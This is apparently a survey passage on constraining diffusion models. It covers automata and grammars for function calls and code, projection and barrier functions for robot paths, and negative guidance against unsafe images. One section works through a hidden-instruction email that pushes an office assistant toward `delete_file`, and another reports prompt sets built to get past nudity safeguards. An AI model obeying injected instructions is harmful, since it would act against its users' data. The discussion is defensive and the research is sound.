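The two passes also give a corrected confidence for each token that takes the rule into account. In the example, the confidence in a dot at the first position falls from 0.6 to 0.39. Using the corrected confidence to choose which tokens to commit makes a large difference when the model is bad at the format. On one set of function calls in Python format, LLaDA scored 60.1 per cent without a constraint, 58.7 per cent with the constraint and the model's original confidence, and 71.4 per cent with the constraint and the corrected confidence.

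A plain backward and forward pass processes positions one at a time, which leaves a GPU mostly idle. Dang and Ermon shorten the chain by combining positions in pairs, then in groups of four, eight and so on, and computing for each group the total probability of getting from any state to any other. The program then draws the state in the middle of the text. Given that state, the two halves are independent, so the program can draw the middle state of each half at the same time, and so on. For 256 positions, each pass needs about eight rounds instead of 256 steps. On 200 function calls with Dream, the plain version took 114 per cent longer than unconstrained generation, and the shortened version 4 per cent longer.

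The percentage is small partly because the baseline was slow, at 24 seconds per answer. The constraint added about a second, or 8 to 9 milliseconds per denoising step if the test used the paper's usual 128 steps. DiffusionGemma fills a canvas in about 12 steps and less than a fifth of a second, so the same delay per step would increase that time by more than half.

### Function calls and other tests

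In a function call, a model asks a program to do something, such as `get_weather(location="NYC")`. The name and arguments must match a list of available functions exactly. Dang and Ermon used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which has a harder part called "live". These are the shares of correct calls in Python format, with the autoregressive scores taken from the public leaderboard:

| | Non-live | Live |
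|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| Dream-7B, constrained | 78.3% | 69.7% |
| LLaDA-8B | 71.4% | 50.3% |
| LLaDA-8B, constrained | 83.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (autoregressive) | 84.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 88.6% | 80.1% |

Constrained Dream nearly matches Llama-3.1-8B but stays ten points behind Qwen3-8B. Without constraints, most of its errors were errors of form, and only 36 per cent of its live calls matched the function's specification. When it could answer in JSON instead of Python format, it got 63.9 per cent right. Typical mistakes were writing "PerPage" for "perPage" and calling a function, `todo.complete`, that didn't exist.

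The constraint helps most when the sampler draws tokens at random instead of taking the most likely ones. Switching to random draws cut Dream's accuracy on live calls in JSON from 63.9 to 22.3 per cent without the constraint, but only from 71.5 to 69.0 per cent with it.

Two puzzle results look even better, partly because of what the automaton encodes. On small Sudoku puzzles, Dream's score rose from 36.4 to 92.4 per cent. The automaton doesn't encode the row and column rules, but it stops the model from overwriting the given digits, which was a common mistake. In Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, the score rose from 53.6 to 100 per cent. The automaton accepts only correct sums that end at the target, so any sampler constrained by it will solve the puzzle.

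Enforcing the SQL grammar raised Dream's share of correct answers only from 52.7 to 53.0 per cent, although about 28 per cent of its unconstrained queries broke the grammar. A query with incorrect syntax often doesn't match the question either. The SQL automata were so large, with up to 19,500 states, that Dang and Ermon had to use a more compact kind in which several paths can produce the same text. The sampler then favours texts with many paths, so the output is still valid but no longer an exact sample.

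### Testing proposals against a grammar

A finite automaton can't describe the syntax of most programming languages, which requires a context-free grammar. *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars* (Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) lets the model propose one token at a time and tests whether the tokens placed so far can still be completed into a valid program.

In the unfinished C++ text `int ▢() { ▢ 2; }`, each gap can hold any amount of text. A finite automaton can describe all the possible completions as "int", then anything, then "() {", and so on. The text passes if the grammar accepts at least one of them, and it does accept `int main() { return 2; }`. If the model proposes "foo()" for the first gap, the result has two pairs of brackets in a row and no completion is valid C++. The sampler rejects this proposal and might accept "foo" instead.

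The algorithm starts from single words and records which grammar symbols can lead the automaton from one state to another. If a symbol B leads from state p to state r, a symbol C leads from r to q, and the grammar says that A can consist of B followed by C, then A leads from p to q. The search succeeds as soon as the symbol for a whole program leads from the automaton's start to its end.

The sampler allows up to 100 rejected proposals. If they run out, or the model reaches its token limit, the program inserts a completion that it can read off from the search. This fallback follows the grammar but ignores the model's probabilities. Mündler and colleagues report results with and without it. For LLaDA-8B, which had to write C++ functions of up to 256 tokens in 32 denoising steps:

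| | Valid syntax | Working code |
|---|---|---|
| No grammar | 13.3% | 3.8% |
| Grammar, no fallback | 36.1% | 5.0% |
| Grammar with fallback | 99.7% | 5.3% |

The fallback makes another 64 per cent of the programs valid, but almost none of these work. Without the fallback, programs often fail because the test allows any amount of text in a gap, while a masked diffusion model has a fixed number of masks. In one case, LLaDA had one mask left in a molecule string that needed several more characters. Counting the masks exactly would fix this, but doing so made the automaton too large to be practical.

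The number of denoising steps affects working code far more than the grammar does. The same tests with Dream-7B, again in per cent:

| Denoising steps for 256 tokens | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax, no grammar | 8.1 | 40.5 | 60.1 | 81.1 | 98.2 |
| Valid syntax, grammar with fallback | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Working code, no grammar | 1.4 | 6.6 | 21.0 | 24.5 | 34.1 |
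| Working code, grammar with fallback | 4.9 | 9.5 | 22.4 | 24.1 | 34.8 |

Dream writes valid C++ 98 per cent of the time without a grammar constraint when it commits one token per step. Most of the syntax errors it makes with fewer steps therefore come from committing many tokens at once. This also damages the program's logic, which a grammar can't repair, so increasing the number of steps is the first fix to try when a model writes broken code.

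The same test also works for autoregressive models that fill several gaps. Mündler and colleagues removed one to three random stretches from finished C++ functions. The models filled one gap at a time, with a placeholder comment in the gaps still to come. For DeepSeek Coder with 33 billion parameters:

| | 1 gap | 2 gaps | 3 gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax, no grammar | 93.1% | 66.3% | 36.4% |
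| Valid syntax, grammar with fallback | 100% | 97.8% | 93.5% |
| Working code, no grammar | 69.8% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Working code, grammar with fallback | 71.4% | 34.3% | 15.4% |

Working code becomes much rarer with each additional gap, and a larger model helps little. Without the grammar, the 6.7-billion-parameter version did only as well on two gaps as the smaller one. This is consistent with fill-in-the-middle training on single gaps. The study did not test diffusion models on these tasks, so it is still unclear whether they would do better.

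### Looking ahead with the model's own guesses

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead-Then-Verify*, object that a grammar test which ignores the number of masks accepts texts that can't be completed. For example, a C loop written as `for (▢)`, with a single mask between the brackets, can't be completed because it needs two semicolons, which normally take two tokens. The grammar test still accepts the closing bracket.

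The LAVE method tests a proposed token by filling in the masks to its left. It draws ten different fillings from the model's current predictions, up to the last committed token, and checks each with an ordinary parser like those used in autoregressive decoding. LAVE accepts the token if at least one filling is a valid beginning of a program, since this proves that the text can still become valid with exactly the masks it has.

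LAVE may reject a good token if all ten fillings are invalid. Zhang and colleagues tested how often this happens by masking about a fifth of the tokens in correct program beginnings. At least one of ten fillings was valid in 98.1 per cent of cases for Dream and 97.3 per cent for LLaDA. After five rejections in a row, LAVE escapes the dead end by committing the last filling that passed. This text comes from the model's own predictions, unlike the text that Mündler and colleagues' fallback inserts.

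With 128 denoising steps, LAVE raised the share of Dream's C++ outputs that were valid from 76.2 to 96.0 per cent, and the share that worked from 25.6 to 33.5 per cent. The grammar test reached 87.6 and 29.1 per cent in the same comparison. Zhang and colleagues probably ran it without the fallback, since 87.6 per cent is close to the 90.7 per cent that the test's developers report for that setting. The figures for working code are the fairer comparison because the fallback hardly changes them.

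With LAVE, generation took 3 per cent longer for JSON, on average over four models, and 27 per cent longer for C++. The LAVE paper calls the overhead negligible, which is true for JSON but not for C++.

One shortcut is to make the diffusion model write strictly from left to right, so that standard blocking applies. This helped in most of the tests, but the share of LLaDA's C++ output that was valid fell from 74.2 to 66.3 per cent. In one example, Dream repeated the same if-statement until it ran out of space.

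LAVE does not guarantee a finished output either. The committed text can always be extended to a valid program, but that program may not fit within the length limit. All the remaining invalid outputs had reached this limit, typically because the model kept adding spaces or line breaks, each of which was valid.

Even with a grammar and one token per step, the diffusion models showed no clear lead over two autoregressive models of similar size in writing working C++. Dream reached 39.0 per cent and LLaDA 26.8, compared with 38.4 for Llama-3-8B and 60.4 for Qwen2.5-7B.

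### Nested data with fields in any order

JSON is hard to enforce because the fields of an object may come in any order, but each required field must appear once. An automaton must track which fields the model has already written. With ten required fields there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, and with twenty there are more than a million. A context-free grammar for this rule also grows exponentially with the number of fields. Earlier exact methods, including DINGO and the method of Dang and Ermon, therefore require the fields to appear in one fixed order.

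*DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shows that this shortcut can greatly reduce accuracy. On 2,495 function calls, DiffusionGemma got 37.3 per cent right when the constraint fixed the order and 81.6 per cent when it allowed any order. LLaDA2.2 rose from 72.7 to 81.6 per cent. Every output fitted the schema in all four cases, so checking validity alone would not have revealed the loss. Without a constraint, the models did equally well whether the prompt set a fixed order or allowed any order. The fixed-order constraint excluded valid answers that the models were more likely to produce, and forced them into less likely ones.

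DConstrain avoids the huge automaton by keeping the list of written fields in a separate record, which it updates during generation. Suppose the token "}}", which closes two nested objects, is a candidate. It is valid only if the outer object already has all its required fields. DConstrain prepares a single procedure in advance that closes the inner object, checks the outer object's fields, and then closes the outer object. During generation, it runs this procedure on the actual record, and only for situations that can arise in the current block. The CPU does this work while the GPU runs the network. DConstrain can then pick the most likely valid text, as DINGO does, or draw an exact sample.

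When any order was allowed, an optimised version of DINGO could prepare only 71 to 86 per cent of these schemas within three minutes. DConstrain prepared all of them, typically in under a second, and generated 1.6 to 17 times as many tokens per second as an optimised version of LAVE, depending on the model and the order setting. On a harder collection of schemas, DConstrain could prepare only 81 to 83 per cent, even with a fixed order, mostly because it does not support some features of the schema language.

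Cao and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma inside vLLM and LLaDA2.2 inside SGLang. DiffusionGemma's lack of dependable JSON control in the standard versions of these programs therefore comes from the software, not the model.

### Why exact steps don't give an exact result

The strictest goal is to sample as if the unconstrained model had generated many outputs and a program had discarded the invalid ones. Thimmaiah, Marinov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Twist, Don't Tilt* that an exact draw in every denoising step does not achieve this. It fails because the model changes its predictions after each step.

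Their example is a three-letter text that must consist of any number of a's, including none, followed by at least one b. The last letter is already b. The model fills the second position and then the first, and it initially gives a and b equal chances at both. If the second letter is b, any first letter is valid. If the second letter is a, the first must also be a, which currently has a probability of 0.5. An exact draw for this step therefore picks a for the second position with a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or one third.

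Once this a is in place, however, the model raises the probability of another a in front of it to 0.9, so a valid output is more likely than the first prediction suggested. If a program discarded the invalid outputs of the unconstrained model, the second letter would be a with a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or 47 per cent instead of 33. The exact step gives too little probability to every choice that, once made, raises the chance of a valid output.

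The remedy, called TWISTER, is sequential Monte Carlo. After each step, it multiplies a candidate's weight by

(probability of a valid ending, new predictions) / (probability of a valid ending, old predictions)

In the example, this ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for the letter a and 1 for b. It changes the odds from 1 to 2 into the correct 9 to 10. The exact sampler computes both probabilities anyway, but each additional candidate requires its own runs of the network.

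Thimmaiah and colleagues also measured the bias in trained models, including Dream and LLaDA, by comparing their constrained samples with the valid outputs among 40,000 unconstrained ones. Their rules were simple patterns in which each letter stood for a group of tokens. These tests measured distance from the right distribution, not answer quality. Correcting the similar bias in left-to-right decoding improved accuracy only slightly, so the bias probably doesn't need correcting in an application that needs one good function call. There is more reason to correct it in fuzzing, which needs many varied inputs.

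### An automaton that allows only read-only tools

For a safety rule, preventing forbidden outputs matters much more than matching the model's distribution. For example, an office assistant might have five functions it can call: `read_file`, `search_mail`, `search_web`, `send_mail` and `delete_file`. The developer wants it to look things up but never change anything, so the automaton accepts only calls to the first three.

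Suppose the assistant reads an email with hidden instructions to delete a file, and the model then gives `delete_file` a probability of 0.98, `read_file` 0.015 and `search_mail` 0.005. No valid ending follows the name `delete_file`, so β is zero there and the sampler can't choose it. After rescaling, `read_file` has a probability of 0.75 and `search_mail` 0.25. `delete_file` would be excluded even if the model had given it a probability of 0.999999. The exclusion depends only on a correct automaton and a sampler that applies it, not on the model's training or how cleverly the hidden instructions are written. The automaton also rules out mixtures such as `read_mail`, which a factorized prediction could produce from halves of two real names.

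This certainty requires a method whose output is valid by construction. LAVE can run out of space in the middle of a call, so the receiving program must discard any unfinished call. The fallback of Mündler and colleagues is a bigger problem here, because it would complete a stalled call with arbitrary arguments that fit the grammar. That may be acceptable in a draft program, but not in a command that runs immediately.

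The automaton should also accept an answer without a call. In one of Dang and Ermon's examples, Dream produced prose when the task required a function call, and the constraint turned the prose into a correct call. The same constraint would also have removed a refusal. In the office example, the model gave `read_file` very little probability, but if the automaton accepts only calls, the sampler has to call either `read_file` or `search_mail`.

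The automaton doesn't block harmful arguments that fit the schema. It accepts `read_file(path="passwords.txt")`, and it accepts `search_web(query="...")` with a customer's card number as the query. Both calls are read-only, but the second sends the number to an outside company. The developer can tighten the file path rule, for example by accepting only paths that begin with "reports/". A search query is free text, and no list of permitted strings can separate queries that reveal private information from those that don't.

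Arguments can be wrong even when there is no attacker. When a user asked to set an air conditioner to cool mode, constrained Dream also set the fan to "HIGH" and the temperature to 24 degrees, neither of which the user had mentioned. The constraint allowed both values because they fitted the specification.

Enforcing the correct format can even increase harm. Dang and Ermon warn that their method could help someone generate valid but malicious tool calls or database queries. Without the constraint, almost two-thirds of Dream's live calls in Python format broke the specification, and a program would normally reject such calls. With the constraint, they all have the right form, including any that an attacker has asked for. Suresh and colleagues note that some important constraints, such as avoiding toxic text, lie outside formal languages. An automaton that blocks a list of insults would still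 allow a threat made entirely of permitted words.

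## Numerical and physical limits enforced by projection

Automata and grammars define which strings are valid, but many rules limit a quantity instead. A robot must keep its distance from every wall, a simulated material must have a certain porosity, and a text must score below some threshold on a toxicity classifier. Diffusion models can enforce such rules by projection, which moves a sample to the nearest point that satisfies the rule. If a vector's length may be at most 1, the point (3, 4), whose length is 5, moves to (0.6, 0.8). In general, for a set C of permitted points,

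P(x) = the point y in C that minimises ‖y − x‖²

### Projecting at every step

Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, add a projection to every denoising step:

x ← P(x + γ · score + √(2γ) · ε)

Here γ is the step size and ε is random noise. A single projection at the end can also satisfy the rule, but no later step can repair any flaws it introduces. For example, porosity can be measured as the share of pixels darker than a threshold. To raise it, the projection darkens the lighter pixels closest to the threshold, which can leave stray specks. If more denoising steps follow, the network can turn the specks into plausible pores. In tests by Christopher and colleagues, correcting only the final image visibly reduced its quality. Projecting at every step met the porosity target exactly and matched the image quality of a conditional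 model that often missed the target.

Projection also kept generated paths clear of obstacles absent from the training data. With one attempt per problem, it found a collision-free path every time on both test maps. A conditional diffusion model succeeded 77.1 per cent of the time on one map and 53.3 per cent on the other, and passing its paths to an optimiser did not raise either figure.

The method guarantees a permitted result only for convex sets, in which the straight line between any two permitted points is also permitted. A room with a pillar is not convex. If two neighbouring points of a path lie inside the pillar, projection moves each to its nearest exit, but these exits may be on opposite sides, so that the line between them crosses the pillar. The method therefore isn't guaranteed to avoid obstacles, even though it scored perfectly on them in tests. Convexity isn't always necessary,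 though. The porosity rule is not convex, but a program can still find the nearest permitted image by sorting the pixels by brightness.

*Denoising as Projection* (2026) distinguishes projection from some related methods that limit only the average over many outputs. An average limit could be enough for a collection of materials, but it would allow an individual robot path to hit a wall.

### Projecting the prediction instead of the noise

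Early in denoising, a path is a random scatter of points across the map. Pushing each point out of the obstacles chooses a side for it before the model has found a route. Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026), in *DiRecT*, therefore apply the rule to the clean plan that the model predicts at each step. An optimiser finds a permitted plan close to the prediction, and the sampler shifts the noisy plan by the same correction:

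noisy plan ← noisy plan + α · (corrected prediction − prediction)

The factor α is the weight of the clean plan in the noisy one at that step. Giaretta and colleagues tested the method on a ball that must cross a maze with added obstacles, in two layouts called "broad" and "narrow". They counted a run as safe only if the ball itself, and not just its planned path, avoided every obstacle:

| | Safe runs, broad | Safe runs, narrow | Seconds per plan, broad |
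|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Gradient guidance | 4% | 0% | 3.6 |
| Projecting the noisy plan | 22% | 78% | 46 |
| SafeDiffuser | 4% | 0% | 149 |
| DiRecT | 97% | 94% | 18 |

Projecting the noisy plan was fairly safe on the narrow layout, but its task score was 0.16, a tenth of DiRecT's 1.62, so many of the safe runs probably made little progress. On a robot arm that had to avoid pillars, DiRecT was safe in all 100 trials, gradient guidance in 88 and projection of the noisy plan in 77.

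DiRecT guarantees a plan that satisfies the constraints if the optimiser solves its final optimisation problem. A single projection at the end would give the same guarantee, but the earlier corrections help by giving the optimiser a plan that already nearly satisfies the constraints.

Correcting the prediction directly can still produce an unrealistic result. If a rule fixes the height of a wave at one moment, the nearest permitted wave differs only at that moment, so it has a sudden jump. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe, 2026) instead adjusts the noisy sample until the denoiser's prediction satisfies the rule. The denoiser has learned to output smooth waves, so the heights at neighbouring moments change too. The sampler then adds fresh noise and repeats the procedure, which keeps the samples from collapsing onto a few nearby solutions.

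They tested this on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of chaotic waves. Within a small tolerance, 82.7 per cent of samples met the rule, compared with 0.8 per cent when projecting the noisy sample and 1.0 per cent for the best alternative. On two-dimensional test data the figures were 79.0, 1.4 and 31.6 per cent, but the samples were no closer to the correct distribution than those of the best alternative. The method also needs a rule with a gradient, and it uses a single prediction in place of all compatible clean samples, which leaves a bias that further repetitions don't remove.

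### Control barrier functions

Control theory has another way to keep a system within limits. Let b(x) be a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, so that state x is safe when b(x) ≥ 0. The margin is a control barrier function if, in every safe state, some available action satisfies

(rate of change of b) + α(b) ≥ 0

This α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, unrelated to the factor in DiRecT. With α(b) = 0.5b, a robot two metres from a wall may approach it at no more than 1 metre per second. The limit falls to 0.25 metres per second at half a metre and to zero at the wall.

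*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2023) applies this condition to the denoising process instead of the robot's movement. The points of a noisy path usually start outside the limits, where b is negative and the condition forces b to rise. At each step, the method solves a small optimisation problem to find the update closest to the model's own that satisfies the condition. If α(b) = εb, a violation of size V shrinks to at most V · e^(−εs) after denoising for a time s, a bound that approaches zero without reaching it. In maze tests, the worst violation fell from about 1 to less than a millionth, while the task score fell from 1.02 to around 0.8.

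A point that reaches the edge of an obstacle can get stuck there, because the condition stops it from crossing. Xiao and colleagues call this a local trap, and offer two variants that relax the condition in the early steps. Their method, SafeDiffuser, has done poorly in later comparisons. *PC-Diffuser* (2026) tested its three versions on driving scenes in which the underlying planner always crashed. They still crashed in 79 to 89 per cent of the scenes, while the paper's own barrier method crashed in 10 per cent. In *D-SafeMPC* (2026), Sayar, Daş and colleagues combine barrier guidance with an optimiser that refines the plan at every denoising step. They report better safety than earlier methods in simulation, and also ran the method on a physical robot arm.

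### Between the waypoints and outside the model

Most of these methods check a path only at a list of waypoints. Suppose a robot moves in a straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 0) past a round pillar of radius 0.5 at the origin. Both endpoints are clear of the pillar, but the robot drives through the middle of it. If time t runs from 0 to 1, the squared distance to the centre minus the squared radius is

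(2t − 1)² − 0.25

This quantity is 0.75 at both ends and −0.25 halfway. *Continuous-Time Motion Planning and Steering with Global Convergence* (Amiri, Didari and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the quantity is a polynomial when the path is made of polynomials. Its method, GlobMP, requires the polynomial to be non-negative over the whole interval, so no collision can go undetected between two checks.

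GlobMP can plan from scratch or correct a path from a diffusion model. In a test with 12 robots around a conveyor, its single plan succeeded in eight of ten cases, while DiRecT and the other baselines failed in all ten. Amiri and colleagues prove that the method approaches the smoothest possible path, even though the obstacles make the problem non-convex. The proof assumes that the obstacles' positions and movements are known and that the search starts from a fine grid of candidate paths. The experiments used quicker heuristic starts, so their paths may not be the smoothest possible.

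A guarantee about a path does not cover obstacles missing from the program's map. When Amiri and colleagues steered a humanoid robot, they found that most failures of its learned policies came from unfamiliar observations, which constraints on motion cannot detect. They had Claude Opus 5.5, a general AI model, look at the scene and choose the constraints. If the model chooses wrongly, for example by overlooking a cup, the robot can hit the cup while following a path certified to satisfy every constraint on the list.

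In the maze experiments, the ball could also drift off the planned path as a controller pushed it along. Giaretta and colleagues reduced this drift by adding approximate equations of motion as constraints. For equations that are only partly correct, *Softly Constrained Denoisers for Diffusion Models Applied to Partial Differential Equations* (2025) trains the denoiser to adjust how much it relies on them. The samples may then not satisfy the equations exactly, but forcing them to satisfy a wrong equation exactly would make them less accurate.

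### Planning one action at a time

A planner that chooses actions in sequence can block any action that would cause an immediate collision, much as locally constrained decoding blocks invalid tokens. Both can still reach dead ends. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs 20² / (2 · 5) = 40 metres to stop. If it is heading for a wall 30 metres away, it hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash.

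A barrier function can prevent this if its margin includes the braking distance:

b = distance to the wall − speed² / (2 · 5)

The margin is already −10 metres in this example, so the condition would have made the car brake earlier. Finding such a margin requires knowing how the car moves, and is much harder for a robot with many joints among moving people. In principle, a diffusion planner does not need such a margin, because it works on the whole path at once and can reduce speed early in the path to prevent a collision at the end.

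Sequential planners avoid many dead ends by searching. *FLASH-CBF-RRT* (2026) grows a tree of short movements, each filtered by a barrier function, and can continue from another branch when one is blocked. It solved all 689 test scenarios without a collision, in a median time of 4.45 milliseconds. *GeoSDF-Diff* (2026), a diffusion planner that receives the distances to obstacles during denoising, succeeded in 65.2 per cent of unfamiliar cluttered scenes, compared with 39.8 per cent for the best earlier diffusion planner. The two papers used different tests, but *GeoSDF-Diff* also recommends search and optimisation when the only goal is to avoid collisions. Diffusion is more useful for proposing natural movements that another program then checks and corrects.

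### Projecting text and molecules

Tokens have no positions in space, so Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, project the model's token probabilities instead. At each denoising step, they look for the probabilities y closest to the model's prediction x′ whose most likely tokens form a permitted sequence. They measure closeness by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For a score that must stay below a threshold, the program reduces

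KL(x′ ‖ y) + λ · v + (μ/2) · v²

where v is the amount by which the score exceeds the threshold. If a text scores 0.40 and the threshold is 0.25, v is 0.15. The weights λ and μ grow after every round in which the text still breaks the rule, so the penalty eventually outweighs closeness.

What the results show depends on how the program checks each rule. One rule required new molecules. The program compared each candidate with a database and, if it was already listed, made the token changes with the smallest penalty that produced an unlisted molecule. This check is exact, and the number of valid new molecules rose from 345 to 511. Another rule limited how hard a molecule is to synthesise. The projection used a model trained to imitate a standard scoring tool, and the tool itself then scored the results. None of the valid molecules exceeded the limit, but the strictest limit left only 353 valid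 molecules, compared with 895 from the unconstrained model.

The evidence from the language tests is more mixed. For questions such as how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", an external program counted the letters and the projection made that number the most likely answer. The same program could also give an autoregressive model the answer. Placing a given word third from the end is a better case for diffusion, because the position of the end is known during sampling. Projection always succeeded at this task, while the other models, including fine-tuned autoregressive ones, failed more than 93 per cent of the time.

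The paper's theorem is weaker than these scores suggest. It assumes small steps, a bounded score function and a set of permitted outputs smooth enough that every point near the set has a single closest point in it. Under these assumptions, it shows only that the distance to the set shrinks at each step, up to a small error. Nobody has shown that the texts a neural classifier accepts form such a set.

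### What a toxicity limit guarantees

For the toxicity test, Cardei and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT-Neo model to classify comments as toxic or not, and used its score as the quantity to limit. The language models had to continue 1,000 toxic prompts. PPLM, an older method for autoregressive models, adjusts the network's internal values along a classifier's gradient. Coherence is another language model's rating out of 100:

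| | Score above 0.25 | Score above 0.75 | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.2% | 13.1% | 18.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 with FUDGE, strongest setting | 30.6% | 11.7% | 81.8 | 38.9 |
| GPT-2 with PPLM | 16.1% | 4.0% | 46.4 | 18.9 |
| MDLM (masked diffusion) | 32.1% | 17.2% | 46.7 | 20.0 |
| MDLM, projected below 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 61.6 | 20.2 |

Projection kept every text below the threshold with little change in coherence, although the unprojected texts were already poor. In a separate timing test, generation with projection took 87 times as long on average but only about twice as long for the median text, so a minority of difficult texts accounted for nearly all the extra time. *Primal-Dual Guided Decoding for Constrained Discrete Diffusion* (2026) puts the method's overhead at 5 to 20 times.

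The table leaves out the simplest alternative, which is to retry until a text passes. About a third of MDLM's texts scored above 0.25, so retrying would take about 1.5 attempts on average if all prompts were equally risky. Retrying would give the same guarantee and would work with any language model. Projection is worth using only for prompts on which nearly every attempt fails.

In both cases the guarantee covers only the classifier's score, which may not reflect the harm a text can do. A classifier trained on rude comments may give a low score to polite instructions for poisoning someone, and projection would leave them unchanged. The threshold also matters, since a limit of 0.75 accepts a text with a predicted 70 per cent probability of being toxic.

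Like resampling, projection can over-optimize a flawed classifier. It starts from a toxic text and searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier accept it, which may be an odd word choice that lowers the score but leaves the insult intact. The toxicity test had no second classifier or human judges to detect this, so its zero violations don't show how many texts were still toxic.

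## Keeping image generators away from unsafe content

Developers have used guidance as a safety measure for longest in image diffusion. The simplest form is the negative prompt, a description of what the picture should not show, such as "nudity, blood". At each denoising step, the network predicts the clean image with the user's prompt, with the negative prompt and with no prompt, and the sampler computes

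with prompt − λ · (with negative prompt − without prompt)

Suppose the model predicts a pixel's brightness as 0.6 with the user's prompt, 0.7 with the negative prompt and 0.5 with a blank prompt. With a strength λ of 0.5, the sampler uses 0.6 − 0.5 · (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5. A common shortcut replaces the blank prompt in classifier-free guidance with the negative prompt, so the sampler needs only two predictions. In both versions the strength is fixed, so the sampler steers away from nudity even when the prompt is harmless, such as a request for a picture of a lighthouse.

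### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, turned this idea into a safeguard for Stable Diffusion, an open image generator whose developers had trained it on largely unfiltered pictures from the web. The unsafe concept is a fixed list of 20 terms, from "hate" to "cruelty". The sampler combines three noise predictions:

blank + γ · [(prompt − blank) − μ · (unsafe − blank)]

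The last part, μ · (unsafe − blank), is the safety term. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed version of the image, and μ has a separate value for each number in that version. μ is zero unless the prompt's prediction minus the unsafe prediction falls below a threshold. Below the threshold, μ grows with the size of the difference, up to 1. The aim is to change only the parts of the image that the prompt is pulling towards the unsafe concept.

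The term is switched off for a warm-up period, the first few of about 50 steps, so that the overall composition can form undisturbed. A momentum term carries part of the earlier corrections forward, which strengthens the correction wherever successive ones point in the same direction.

To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 real users' prompts that were likely to produce inappropriate images. This set, called I2P, covers seven categories, including violence, self-harm and sexual content. They generated ten images per prompt and counted an image as unsafe if either of two classifiers flagged it. The last column shows the Fréchet inception distance on ordinary captions (lower is better):

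| | Warm-up steps | Threshold | Unsafe images | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | – |
| Weak | 15 | 0 | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 0.01 | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 7 | 0.025 | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 0 | 1 | 9% | 18.8 |

The researchers believe most of the images still flagged at the maximum setting were harmless. In a user study, about 63 per cent of judgements rated the safeguarded image as equal or better in quality. The paper concludes that users slightly preferred these images, but the figure includes ties, so it doesn't support that conclusion.

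The method also helps people who never asked for anything unsafe. Without the method, prompts made up of a nationality and the word "body" produced nudity in 35 per cent of images on average, and "Japanese body" did so in over 75 per cent. The strong setting reduced these figures to about 9 and 12 per cent.

However, the weight μ shrinks as the prompt's prediction gets closer to the unsafe one, even though this closeness probably means the image is turning unsafe. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, point out that the weight should instead increase with the risk of an unsafe image. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2024), which uses the image version of the NOT operator, also notes that the weight in Safe Latent Diffusion can never exceed its initial value.

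### Steering away from examples

A negative prompt works only for things that someone has thought to describe. Kim and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for Barbie as the face of the world's most famous paintings, and it reproduced the style of Munch's *The Scream*, which the prompt never mentioned. Their safe denoiser instead steers generation away from a set of example images. When they used four versions of *The Scream* as examples, the output still showed Barbie but no longer had the painting's style.

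The method follows from a simple average. Let π be the probability that the current noisy image comes from an unsafe original. The ordinary prediction is then (1 − π) times the average safe image plus π times the average unsafe one. Solving for the safe average gives

safe = ordinary + π / (1 − π) · (ordinary − unsafe)

The strength is the same as for the NOT operator, so it is 0.25 when π is 0.2. If a pixel's ordinary prediction is 0.5 and its unsafe prediction is 0.7, the safe prediction is 0.5 + 0.25 · (0.5 − 0.7) = 0.45.

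With exact values, sampling with this formula would produce only safe images, but Kim and colleagues use approximations that lose this guarantee. They estimate the unsafe prediction as a weighted average of stored unsafe images, giving the most weight to those most compatible with the current noisy image. They can't compute π / (1 − π), which would require comparing the noisy image with billions of safe training images at every step, so they replace it with a constant times the noisy image's average compatibility with the stored examples, and set it to zero below a threshold. They also apply the correction only in the early steps, because a blend of stored images disturbs fine detail later.

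They tested the method on prompts that researchers had designed to get past safeguards against nudity. SAFREE, an earlier method, removes unsafe meaning from the numerical representation of the prompt. The table shows the share of images that a nudity classifier called NudeNet flagged:

| | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% |
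| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% |
| With safe denoiser | 35.4% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% |
| With safe denoiser | 12.7% | 20.7% | 46.9% |

The examples helped Safe Latent Diffusion most on MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts contain no explicit mention of nudity for a text-based method to detect. The examples improved SAFREE's results by 13 to 15 points on all three sets. On its own, the safe denoiser reduced the unsafe share on MMA-Diffusion to 63.3 per cent. Comparing each image with 515 examples added 0.02 seconds to a generation time of about three seconds.

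The results were less consistent when prompts covered several kinds of harm. On CoPro, a set of prompts in seven unsafe categories, adding the safe denoiser to SAFREE lowered the average probability of inappropriate content from 0.153 to 0.144, but raised it for illegal activity and shocking images. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* applies the same idea to text.

### Comparisons from 2026

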